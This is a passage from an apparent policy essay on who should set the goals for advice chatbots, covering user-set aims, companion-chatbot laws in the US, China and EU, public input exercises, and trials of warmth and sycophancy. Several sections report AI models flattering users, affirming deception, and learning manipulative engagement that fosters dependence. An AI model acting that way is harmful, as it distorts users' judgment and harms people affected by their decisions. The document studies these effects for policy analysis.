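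The company then has to store the aim where the user can read and edit it. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, which apply across conversations. With memory turned on, ChatGPT can also use past chats to personalise its answers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. This saves users effort, but it could lead the assistant to rely on revealed preferences again. If Ruth shops every Friday night, the assistant might infer that she enjoys shopping.

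The simplest way to apply an aim is to add it to the text the model reads before answering. A company could also train for it, by building a separate preference model for each of several values and letting the user's choice of mode set the weights. With two values, the reward for an answer would be

reward = w × comfort + (1 − w) × candour

Suppose an answer that takes Ruth's side scores 3 for comfort and 1 for candour, and one that questions her account scores 1 for comfort and 2 for candour. If she chooses a supportive mode, which weights comfort at 0.7 and candour at 0.3, the first answer wins by 2.4 to 1.3. If she asks for a challenge and the weights change to 0.2 and 0.8, the second wins by 1.8 to 1.4. The company still decides which values to score, so Ruth can't give more weight to thrift if nobody has built a model of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that a system rewarded across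 many contexts might persuade users to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy.

Aims also go out of date. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically, as people do in relationships. For example, the assistant could show Ruth what she wrote every three months and ask whether to keep, change or drop it. She would also need to know when a change takes effect. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* explains that edits apply only to future conversations.

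### A rule about spending

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant in January that she wants to save $3,000 by June, and asks it to challenge her before she buys anything over $100. At eleven one night in March, she asks it to buy a $240 coat. The assistant reminds her of her goal, and she replies, "Stop challenging me and buy it."

There is a good case for obeying the later instruction. It is her money, and she may know something now that she didn't know in January. If her preferences have simply changed, it's hard to say why the January ones should have more authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat how to weigh a person's past, present and future selves as an unsolved problem.

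But Ruth made the rule because she expected nights like this one. If an irritated message is enough to cancel it, the rule works only when she doesn't need it. Ulysses faced the same problem with the Sirens, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. The stakes are lower for Ruth, though, since she would only end up with a coat, while Ulysses would have died if his sailors had listened.

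Her reply contains two instructions, one about the coat and one about the rule, and the assistant can treat them differently.

| What Ruth writes | What she is changing | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| "My old coat is torn. Buy it." | One purchase, for a new reason | Buy the coat |
| "I don't care, just buy it." | One purchase | Buy the coat, since it has already reminded her once |
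| "Stop challenging me about money." | The rule | Stop for the night, and ask the next day whether to drop the rule |
| "I've saved the $3,000." | The aim, which she has met | End the rule |

So the assistant follows the later instruction for this purchase and keeps the earlier one until she has had a night's sleep. The assistant shouldn't judge which instruction reflects what Ruth really wants, because it would have to use its own values. The company is a poor judge too, since it may lose a customer by annoying her. Ruth should judge, at a calmer moment. In January she could also choose a stricter rule, under which the assistant waits until morning before buying anything over $100. The delay would then be her own decision, and she could still buy the coat directly from the shop's website, so a bad rule would do her little harm.

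Existing products mostly favour the later instruction. According to OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran*, a Malay edition of its release notes, a feature launched in November 2026 called ChatGPT Wallet lets an AI agent buy things for some US subscribers. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the shop, the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. This should stop the agent from buying the wrong coat, but it does little to stop Ruth from buying a coat that she wants tonight and will regret. The announcement mentions no waiting period or spending cap that she could set.

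### The controls on offer, and who uses them

By late 2026, ChatGPT had many controls, most of them for tone. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) describes a default style and six alternatives, including Candid, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Komando recommends Candid with everything else turned down, because an opening compliment makes people read the rest of an answer too kindly.

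Tone settings don't change the assistant's goal. On a help page, OpenAI shows how the assistant answers in each style when someone asks whether they are overthinking an hour's silence after a message was read. The Efficient answer is that nobody can conclude anything from it, the Candid answer is much the same with encouragement, and the Cynical answer includes jokes, but the advice barely differs. Ruth could choose the bluntest style and still get an answer that accepts her version of the quarrel.

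A user can express a goal more directly in custom instructions. In July 2026 the limit for paid plans rose from 1,500 to 5,000 characters, according to OpenAI. Since September, some adult subscribers have also been able to create a "dot", an agent that keeps working between conversations. The user gives it a goal and defines what it may do on its own, which is close to what supporters of this view want. But a user can easily get round her own instructions. By default, ChatGPT's temporary chats ignore both memory and custom instructions, so Ruth's request to be challenged would not apply if she opened one.

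Users have less control over how much time they spend. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) describes reminders that tell people how long they have been using ChatGPT and suggest a break. These prompts come from the company, unlike a limit that a user sets for herself, such as no conversations after midnight.

There seems to be no public study of how many people change any of these settings. Komando writes that most people have never opened the tone controls, but gives no data. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 that more than 70% of people who had connected health information to ChatGPT had chosen to let it use the data without asking each time. So people do make choices about an assistant's behaviour, at least when the choice saves them trouble. But writing down an aim takes more thought, and people who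 connect their medical records are probably keener than most users.

OpenAI used the figure to justify making the majority's choice the default for everyone who connects later. New health connections now follow the user's general setting for connected apps, which allows low-risk actions without asking unless the user changes it. The same could happen with goals. If most people never state one, the company will decide what a good outcome is for them by setting the default. Supporters of this view could have the assistant ask users what they want the first time they bring it a personal problem, but there would still need to be a default for people who skip the question.

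### Deprivation, crisis and childhood

Some people want little because they have adjusted their preferences to what is available to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on these *adapted preferences*. For example, a woman whose husband controls all the money might ask an assistant to help her stop wanting a job. If she says this calmly and repeats it at every review, then it is her goal by the tests described so far.

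More information might change her mind, for example if she doesn't know that she could open her own bank account. But she may know this and still want what she asked for. The company can't discount every aim that other people have shaped, because that would include a parent's concern for a child. The assistant could tell her about her options, ask whether she would want the same thing if she had her own income, and then help with whatever she decides. This approach would sometimes help a person accept an unjust life. But if a company gave less weight to the aims of poor or dominated people, it would take another decision away from them. Helping someone accept an unjust life seems the less serious mistake, provided the assistant always mentions the ways out.

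Companion apps are a harder case because the company may have created the conditions the user adapts to. If a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night for a year and then says he no longer wants friends, the company has reason to distrust that goal because it serves the company's own interests.

In a crisis, a person may be unable to reflect. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. They say immediate safety should come before empowerment for these users, since an assistant that stopped to explore someone's values could delay urgent help. This is an exception to the view, but users can help define it. Some people with bipolar disorder already write instructions for their doctors to follow if they become ill. A user who is well could likewise tell her assistant that, if she stops sleeping and starts spending heavily,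 it should stop making purchases and urge her to call her sister. The assistant should follow that instruction even if she objects at the time, because she wrote it for a time when she expected her judgment to fail.

Someone still has to recognise when an advance instruction applies, and most of an automatic grader's flags are wrong when the sign it looks for is rare. But for a user prone to episodes, the sign might appear in one conversation in 20. At that rate, 83% of the flags from the grader in the earlier psychosis example would be correct, instead of 9%. An advance instruction therefore gives the assistant permission to act and also identifies a user for whom a warning is likely to be correct.

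Children can't yet set all their own goals, and Sharma and colleagues regard children's deference to parents as appropriate. OpenAI restricts dots and Wallet to adults. Within limits set by her parents, a ten-year-old could still choose small goals, such as getting hints instead of answers in mathematics, and make more of the decisions as she grows up. This works as long as the parents' goals are good for her. But a father might tell the assistant to talk his teenage son out of being gay, and the son might ask it to help him hide everything from his family. The company would then have to decide whose goal to serve, or follow a rule that neither of them wrote.

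## The view that public institutions should set or limit the target

The company has no authority over that father or his son beyond its terms of service. On this view, a legislature, a regulator or a court should write the rule that applies to them both, and should also limit the targets that shape the answers everyone else receives.

The argument begins with scale, because a few companies now shape the advice that more than a billion people get. Suppose a million users a week ask one chatbot whether to leave a partner, and a change to the reward signal raises the share who are told "yes" from 20% to 22%. Another 20,000 people a week would be advised to leave, and none of them could notice the change, because each sees only one answer.

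Ruth's partner may have a better claim to public protection than she does. He lost a relationship partly because of what a company rewarded, yet he never used the product or agreed to its terms.

Users also can't inspect a chatbot's objective. Ruth can read an answer but not the reward weights behind it, so she can't compare chatbots by their targets as she might compare banks by their interest rates. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies' advantages in power and information make such design easier. Competition may not help, since a company that gave up its retention goal alone could lose users to a rival that kept one, a risk that a law binding both companies would remove.

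Public bodies could forbid some targets, make companies disclose the ones they use, or set standards for checking how products affect people, all without deciding whether Ruth should have stayed.

### What the laws do to the target

Existing and proposed laws differ widely in how close they come to the target itself.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the target | What companies must measure or report | Who can act on a breach |
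|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | None | No regular report | Attorney General |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | None | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Injured users |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Limits some ways of keeping minors attached | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Attorney General and injured users |
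| China's measures on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Set design duties aimed partly at dependence | Risks to users, as they arise | Government agencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | No regular report | National authorities |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Would let adults switch off some engagement features | Evidence about design, on demand | National authorities, the European Commission and consumers |

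New York's law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, is the narrowest. It requires companion apps to make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The apps must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human. The Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to the business group EACCNY. The law doesn't stop a company from training its model to maximise active seconds.

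The same is true in California, where SB 243 requires similar crisis protocols and companies must suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors. Legislators removed a provision from an early version of the bill that would also have stopped companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage use. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out that California lets injured people sue, while New York leaves enforcement to the Attorney General.

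From July 2027, the State of California's *California § 22603* (2025) will also require each operator to report how many times it referred users to a crisis service, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. The count will be hard to interpret, because referrals could rise if more users are in distress, if the app grows, or if its detector starts flagging harmless text such as song lyrics. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal's *SB 243* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

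The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* comes closer to limiting the target. It requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists excessive praise, mimicking romance and prompting a minor to return for emotional support. IAPP's *A View from DC* adds asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. A model trained on retention could easily learn any of these techniques, so a company that kept retention as its target would need guardrail metrics for them. The law still allows that target, however, and its limits don't protect adults like Ruth. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) also notes exemptions for general virtual assistants and some business and gaming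 bots.

Oregon's SB 1546 takes effect on the same day, 1 January 2027, and also lets injured users sue. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), both states restrict manipulative engagement more firmly than California does.

In a December 2025 draft, China's regulators proposed banning providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A company can easily get round such a rule by stating its goal as a usage target, such as 5% more daily active users. The draft covered AI that communicates in human-like ways and engages in "emotional interaction". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that this could mean companion apps alone or nearly every chatbot.

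Five Chinese agencies issued the final measures on humanlike interactive AI services in April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks that prompted them. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* reports that providers must promptly identify and respond to risks to users and give them a convenient way to exit. The agencies enforce the measures, so a user seeking damages would have to rely on China's general civil law.

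### Europe's ban on manipulation and its proposed off switch

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI whatever the company's target is. Article 5 applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Harm to someone else counts, so the ban also protects Ruth's partner. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also accepts that a system may learn to manipulate people during training without anyone intending it.

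Ruth would still struggle to show that the ban covers her case. Agreeing with an angry person is not obviously a manipulative technique, and she can't prove what she would have decided without that agreement. She could complain to a national authority, which can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act gives her no claim for damages. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) says the ban was not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

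In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would also have to assess the risks before launch, and all but the smallest firms would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Roeingh notes that the proposal doesn't expressly address model training, although training can produce the agreeable, empathic behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

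The Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November, would cover adults. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), Article 17 would let them switch off four kinds of feature: uninterrupted consumption such as autoplay, notifications unrelated to their own activity, rewards for frequent or timed use, and features that simulate interpersonal relations. It would exempt companies that the KIDS Act covers. An authority wouldn't have to show that a breach was likely to distort anyone's decision (National Law Review, *The Digital Fairness Act*). Consumers could use the remedies EU law already provides against unfair commercial practices.

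Requiring an off switch works better for a video feed than for a chatbot, because autoplay is a separate piece of software, while a chatbot's warmth comes from the same training as the rest of its answers. A company could offer a plainer tone, as ChatGPT's style settings already do, and say it had complied even if the chatbot's advice had not changed.

The features would also stay on until the user turned them off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a critique by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from products that companies have tested on them. Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58%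 preferred to opt in.

Article 34, a less prominent provision, may matter more for the target. Under it, a court or regulator could demand evidence of how a practice is designed, how it works and how it affects consumers, and could hold a refusal against the company. For a chatbot, that evidence might include the reward weights and A/B test results. An investigator looking into the April 2025 update to GPT-4o could have asked for both the favourable retention figures and the staff's warning about flattery.

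The proposal would give users some control over the goal of AI agents that buy things. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet their own criteria, such as those over a certain price, or none. An agent whose provider was paid to suggest a product would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. Ruth could require confirmation for anything over $100, but she could also change the setting at any time, even at eleven at night when she is about to buy a coat.

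### A standard for checking effects on wellbeing

None of these laws requires a company to find out whether its users are better off. The engineering association IEEE published a procedure for doing so in 2020. Its standard 7010 is a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing.

The assessment begins with a list of the people a product may affect, including people who never use it, so a chatbot company would have to consider partners and children as well as users. The team then builds a dashboard of indicators chosen from 12 areas of life: satisfaction with life, feelings, psychological wellbeing, health, work, education, community, culture, the economy, the environment, government and human settlements. For a chatbot that gives relationship advice, the team might choose life satisfaction, loneliness and time spent with friends. It collects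 data before release where it can, collects more afterwards, changes the product in response and repeats the process.

The standard covers much of what people who favour optimising for long-term wellbeing want, and its broad list avoids committing a company to one philosophical account. But it is voluntary and has no pass mark. A company could choose flattering indicators, find that users had become lonelier and keep its retention target without breaching the standard. A regulator could strengthen the standard by making the assessment compulsory for the largest chatbots and requiring companies to publish their indicators before collecting the data, so that they couldn't drop any that gave bad results.

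### Asking the public how a model should behave

The public can also take part without going through a legislature. Companies have run several exercises in which ordinary people help write the rules for a model's behaviour, and these show what a public process could look like.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants voted on one another's statements using Polis, an online tool that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. To rank the statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the approval rates of the groups:

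score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Suppose two groups have 700 and 300 members. One statement has the support of 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, which gives it 69% support overall and a score of about 0.18. Another has the support of 62% of each group and a score of about 0.38. The second ranks higher, although fewer people support it, because neither group rejects it.

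The researchers turned the top statements into a list of principles and trained a small model to follow it. About half of the list overlapped with Anthropic's own principles, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model showed less bias than a model trained on Anthropic's list in tests covering nine social categories, and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing. The exercise later led Anthropic to add a principle about disability to the rules for its commercial models.

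For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ, and explained their reasons. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the company's published rules. The rankings mostly agreed, and OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. It adopted some and rejected or postponed others. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to allow political messages tailored to a particular audience, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of mass targeting. The project produced a revised set of rules but no retrained model whose behaviour outsiders could compare with the old one's.

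Votes on rules may not capture the reasons behind them. For *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. It asked what each person would pay attention to when giving advice. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one way of advising to another had become wiser, and the researchers used these judgments to build a map of values. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. OpenAI funded the work, but nobody trained a model on the map.

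These exercises show that people who disagree about politics can agree on much of how a chatbot should behave, but the exercises don't give the public any power over the target. The organisers chose the participants and the questions, and the companies kept the right to reject the answers. The participants discussed how a model should respond, not whether a company should reward return visits or set its staff a goal for daily users. A citizens' assembly with access to information about such rewards and goals, and a legal right to a response, would be a much stronger test of the view.

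### State paternalism

People who distrust companies with Ruth's private life may trust a government even less. *A View from DC* observes that chatbot bills in effect seek to "regulate loneliness" by deciding what a healthy relationship with a machine is. For the housebound widower who prefers his chatbot to his neighbours, a rule against emotional dependency could mean the government judging how he spends his evenings.

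ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, makes a related criticism of the Digital Fairness Act. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally describe books and television. ITIF is right that "addictive" suggests a diagnosis nobody has made. But consumer law has never required a diagnosis to restrict a sales technique, and apps can send users emotional messages to draw them back, which novels cannot. Legislators could also avoid the word "addictive" and follow the user's own judgment instead, by forbidding companies to prompt users to return after those users have said they want to cut down.

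The objection is harder to answer when a government has aims of its own. China's measures are also meant to safeguard national security and the public interest, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). A state that can tell companies which feelings an assistant may encourage might later tell them which opinions it may encourage. In the United States, a ban on "excessive praise" is open to challenge on free-speech grounds because it regulates what a chatbot may say. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a federal task force created to challenge state AI laws on this and other grounds.

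Supporters of public targets or limits can reduce the danger of intrusion by restricting what public bodies may do. A disclosure rule leaves adults free to use the product as they like, and a ban on a few exploitative techniques preserves most of that freedom. A state-mandated wellbeing score would be much more intrusive, and the evidence for any particular score is weak. The case for public action is therefore strongest for disclosure and for protecting children, and weakest for dictating how companies define wellbeing for adults.

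### Regulators' lag

OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. EU legislation has moved more slowly. The Digital Fairness Act would replace rules that date from 2005. The Commission finished reviewing those rules in October 2024 and proposed the Act two years later. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Act would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found in May 2026 that the EU still had no specific legal framework for AI companions, nine years after the companion app Replika launched.

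A law may describe an older product by the time it takes effect. Autoplay and engagement streaks come from video sites and social media, whereas people keep returning to an AI companion mostly because of what it says.

One remedy is to let the Commission update the details itself. The proposal would allow it to add to the list of banned deceptive designs without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and would extend it to the whole list of unfair practices. However, officials would then be making bans that elected legislators normally make, and EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislature.

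Another approach is to write broad standards, such as "likely to create emotional dependencies", that cover products nobody has invented yet. But companies then can't tell in advance what is legal. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that dependency may appear only after months. Disclosure stays useful for longer than either approach. If companies had to publish the measures they use to train models, choose between them and reward staff, the duty would apply to next year's target as well as this year's, and officials wouldn't have to predict what that target will be.

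### Majorities deciding for minorities

Public institutions answer to majorities, and a majority's idea of good advice may be wrong for a minority. If most voters think adults should move out of their parents' home, an assistant that follows their view will give poor advice to people from families in which three generations live together. Market competition at least lets these people look for a product that suits them.

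Group-aware consensus helps when the minority forms its own group, because a statement's score drops sharply if any group rejects it. It offers little protection to a minority within a larger group. Suppose 50 of the 700 people in the larger group use wheelchairs, and all 50 oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores about 0.92. Polis groups people by their votes across many statements, so people who differ from the rest of their group on a single vital matter may never appear as a separate group.

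Requiring consensus also leaves the hardest questions unanswered. In the Anthropic exercise, the two groups disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither position went into the public's list. The model still has to act when liberty and the common good conflict, and what it does then depends on its other training, which the public did not vote on.

The best reply is for public bodies to set minimum protections and leave the rest open. A rule against lying to users to keep them talking protects both the large family and the wheelchair user without dictating how either should live. Legislatures can also prevent a majority from voting away some protections, as they do with discrimination law. But even minimum protections can reflect the majority's values. For example, a gay teenager needs an assistant that won't help his father try to change his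 sexuality, but in some countries most voters would side with the father.

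## Do satisfied users end up better off?

If satisfied users usually end up better off, who sets the target matters much less. A company could train its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings and expect its users' lives to improve as the ratings rose. But if satisfaction is a poor guide to wellbeing, a company that raises its ratings may be doing nothing for its users, or may be harming them.

There are two ways to look for an answer, and they can give opposite results. A company can compare satisfied users of a chatbot with dissatisfied ones and see who is doing better a month later. Or it can compare a version of the chatbot that satisfies many users with a version that satisfies fewer. Suppose it did both for people who had asked for advice about a relationship:

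| Version | Satisfied users | Regret among satisfied users | Regret among dissatisfied users | Regret among all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Flattering | 80% | 20% | 40% | 24% |

The flattering version satisfies more users but also leaves more users regretting what they did. Within each version, though, satisfied users are 20 percentage points less likely to have regrets, so an analyst who looked at only one version would conclude that satisfaction is a good sign. The analyst would have to compare the versions to see what users gain or lose when a company raises satisfaction.

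That comparison is fair only if the two groups of users are alike to begin with, so researchers assign people to versions at random. Randomised trials deserve the most weight, followed by studies of people using chatbots as they please, and then surveys taken at a single moment.

### Advice that people follow

The trial that Anderson and colleagues cite came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. In eight, GPT-4o discussed the person's problem, under instructions that varied in how much they stressed safety, whether they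 asked for concrete advice and whether they included personal details about the user. In the ninth, it chatted about the person's hobbies.

About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where GPT-4o also made suggestions. People were not much more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that autograders rated as high-stakes, and 62% followed advice about problems of very high severity.

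Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than people who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. In every condition, roughly 6–8% of people had crossed the threshold for probable depression or anxiety, so the average does not seem to hide a group that the advice harmed.

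Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so the result shows only that 20 minutes on a personal problem did no more for wellbeing than 20 minutes on hobbies. It doesn't show that AI advice is useless, since both conversations may have helped a little, or neither may have. The trial also can't show whether a friend, a leaflet or an evening's thought would have done better. And few people would expect a single conversation to change scores on ten questionnaires three weeks later.

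At the trial's follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies showed the same pattern, and their gain in wellbeing was, if anything, slightly larger. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better later. Others may report following advice and feeling better because they think the researchers want to hear it. Comparing satisfied users with dissatisfied ones is therefore a poor test of whether advice works, though a company could easily present the difference as proof.

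Giving GPT-4o personal details about the user did make a small difference. With those details, 77.7% of users followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. Even these users did no better than the hobby group. The chatbot was also safer than one people would find online, because a second model checked every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without that check, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

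### Four weeks of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made the chatbot warm and chatty, with jokes, claims of feelings and signs of interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, from very cold to very warm. They also assigned participants to discuss either emotional matters or British politics.

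This study comes close to the comparison a company needs, because the researchers raised satisfaction by changing the chatbot and then looked at how people were doing. Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after each conversation. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more.

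After four weeks, emotional health was the same in both groups. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of one person's score from the average), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with friends and family, differed by 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero. A company that ran a short A/B test would have chosen the warm versions because users rated them higher, but most of that advantage disappeared within a month.

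People who talked to warm versions became more attached, though. They reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more intention to seek AI companionship in future (by nearly 6 points). Kirk and colleagues also found that, across all versions, 23.0% of participants grew sadder to leave the chatbot over time even as they liked it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. Retention among these users could hold steady or rise while their enjoyment fell.

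This falls short of addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people might also feel sadder in the last week of an evening class. Nearly half of the participants came to like the chatbot more and to miss it more, as people usually do with something good.

In two comparisons, participants' ratings of how helpful the chatbot was were a better guide to their wellbeing than how much they liked it. Participants rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month, and wellbeing did not differ between the two groups either. People who discussed emotional matters liked the chatbot slightly more than people who discussed politics, by 2 points, but found it 4 points less helpful. They also ended the month in slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Two comparisons in one trial don't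 prove much, but a thumbs-up combines liking and helpfulness, and a company could ask about them separately at almost no cost.

Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, the closest this research has to a group without AI. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters every weekday had about the same emotional health as people who had stopped after one conversation. Those who had discussed politics were doing slightly better. This suggests that emotional conversations did no harm but took time that could have gone to something more worthwhile. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have either one conversation or a month of them. The chatbot also ran on Llama-3.1-70B, which was far behind the best models of 2025, and a more capable model might have given emotional support with some lasting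 benefit.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial in 2025, with 981 people who used ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, again with no group that went without AI. None of these conditions made much consistent difference to how lonely or dependent people were. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and this was the clearest pattern in the results. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or loneliness led to heavy use. In either case, a company that ranked these users by time spent would have put many of the worst-off at the top.

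### Agreement after a quarrel

The trial closest to Ruth's case is about flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. If people approved of someone's behaviour in 40 cases out of 100, the models would approve in about 60. The models affirmed users' actions even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

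Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants got either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disagreed more readily. After a single conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship, and more convinced that they had been right. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that participants also rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

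Because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, the flattery must have caused both the higher ratings and the greater reluctance to reconcile. A company that compared the two versions on user ratings and intention to return would have picked the sycophantic one on both measures.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do just after the conversation, and nobody checked months later whether the friendships had survived, so these experiments don't show that anyone ended up worse off. Some people are also right not to apologise. A woman whose partner really is controlling may be better off for hearing that she has done nothing wrong, but she can't tell whether that's true from a chatbot that takes nearly everyone's side. The experiments are strong evidence that flattery can improve ratings while worsening judgment, but weaker evidence about its effect on wellbeing.

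Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment fills part of this gap because its participants learned how their purchases turned out. They had first rated two chatbots about equally, but later regretted far more of the purchases they made with one of them. Together, the two experiments show that people can fail to notice bad advice when they first rate it, and sometimes prefer it. Neither experiment had participants live with the consequences of an important decision.

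### Ratings of real conversations

Paid volunteers may behave differently from people who open an app because something is wrong. Sharma and colleagues studied real Claude users, but did not assign them to groups. As described earlier, users approved of potentially distorting conversations more often than average, but less often once they had visibly acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just that people who talk about relationships rate generously.

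The classifier mostly recognised a distorted action by signs of regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted, so the conversations it picked out were almost guaranteed to have low ratings. We can't conclude from them that ratings eventually catch the bad outcomes, because someone like Ruth, whose regret comes later, still counts as satisfied.

Visible damage was rare. Users adopted a false belief in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day. Sharma and colleagues regard the rates as lower bounds, since most people never tell the chatbot what happened afterwards. In the conversations with the potential to distort beliefs, Claude seldom invented anything. It usually agreed with what the user already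 suspected, often about what another person was thinking, and the user then built on that agreement.

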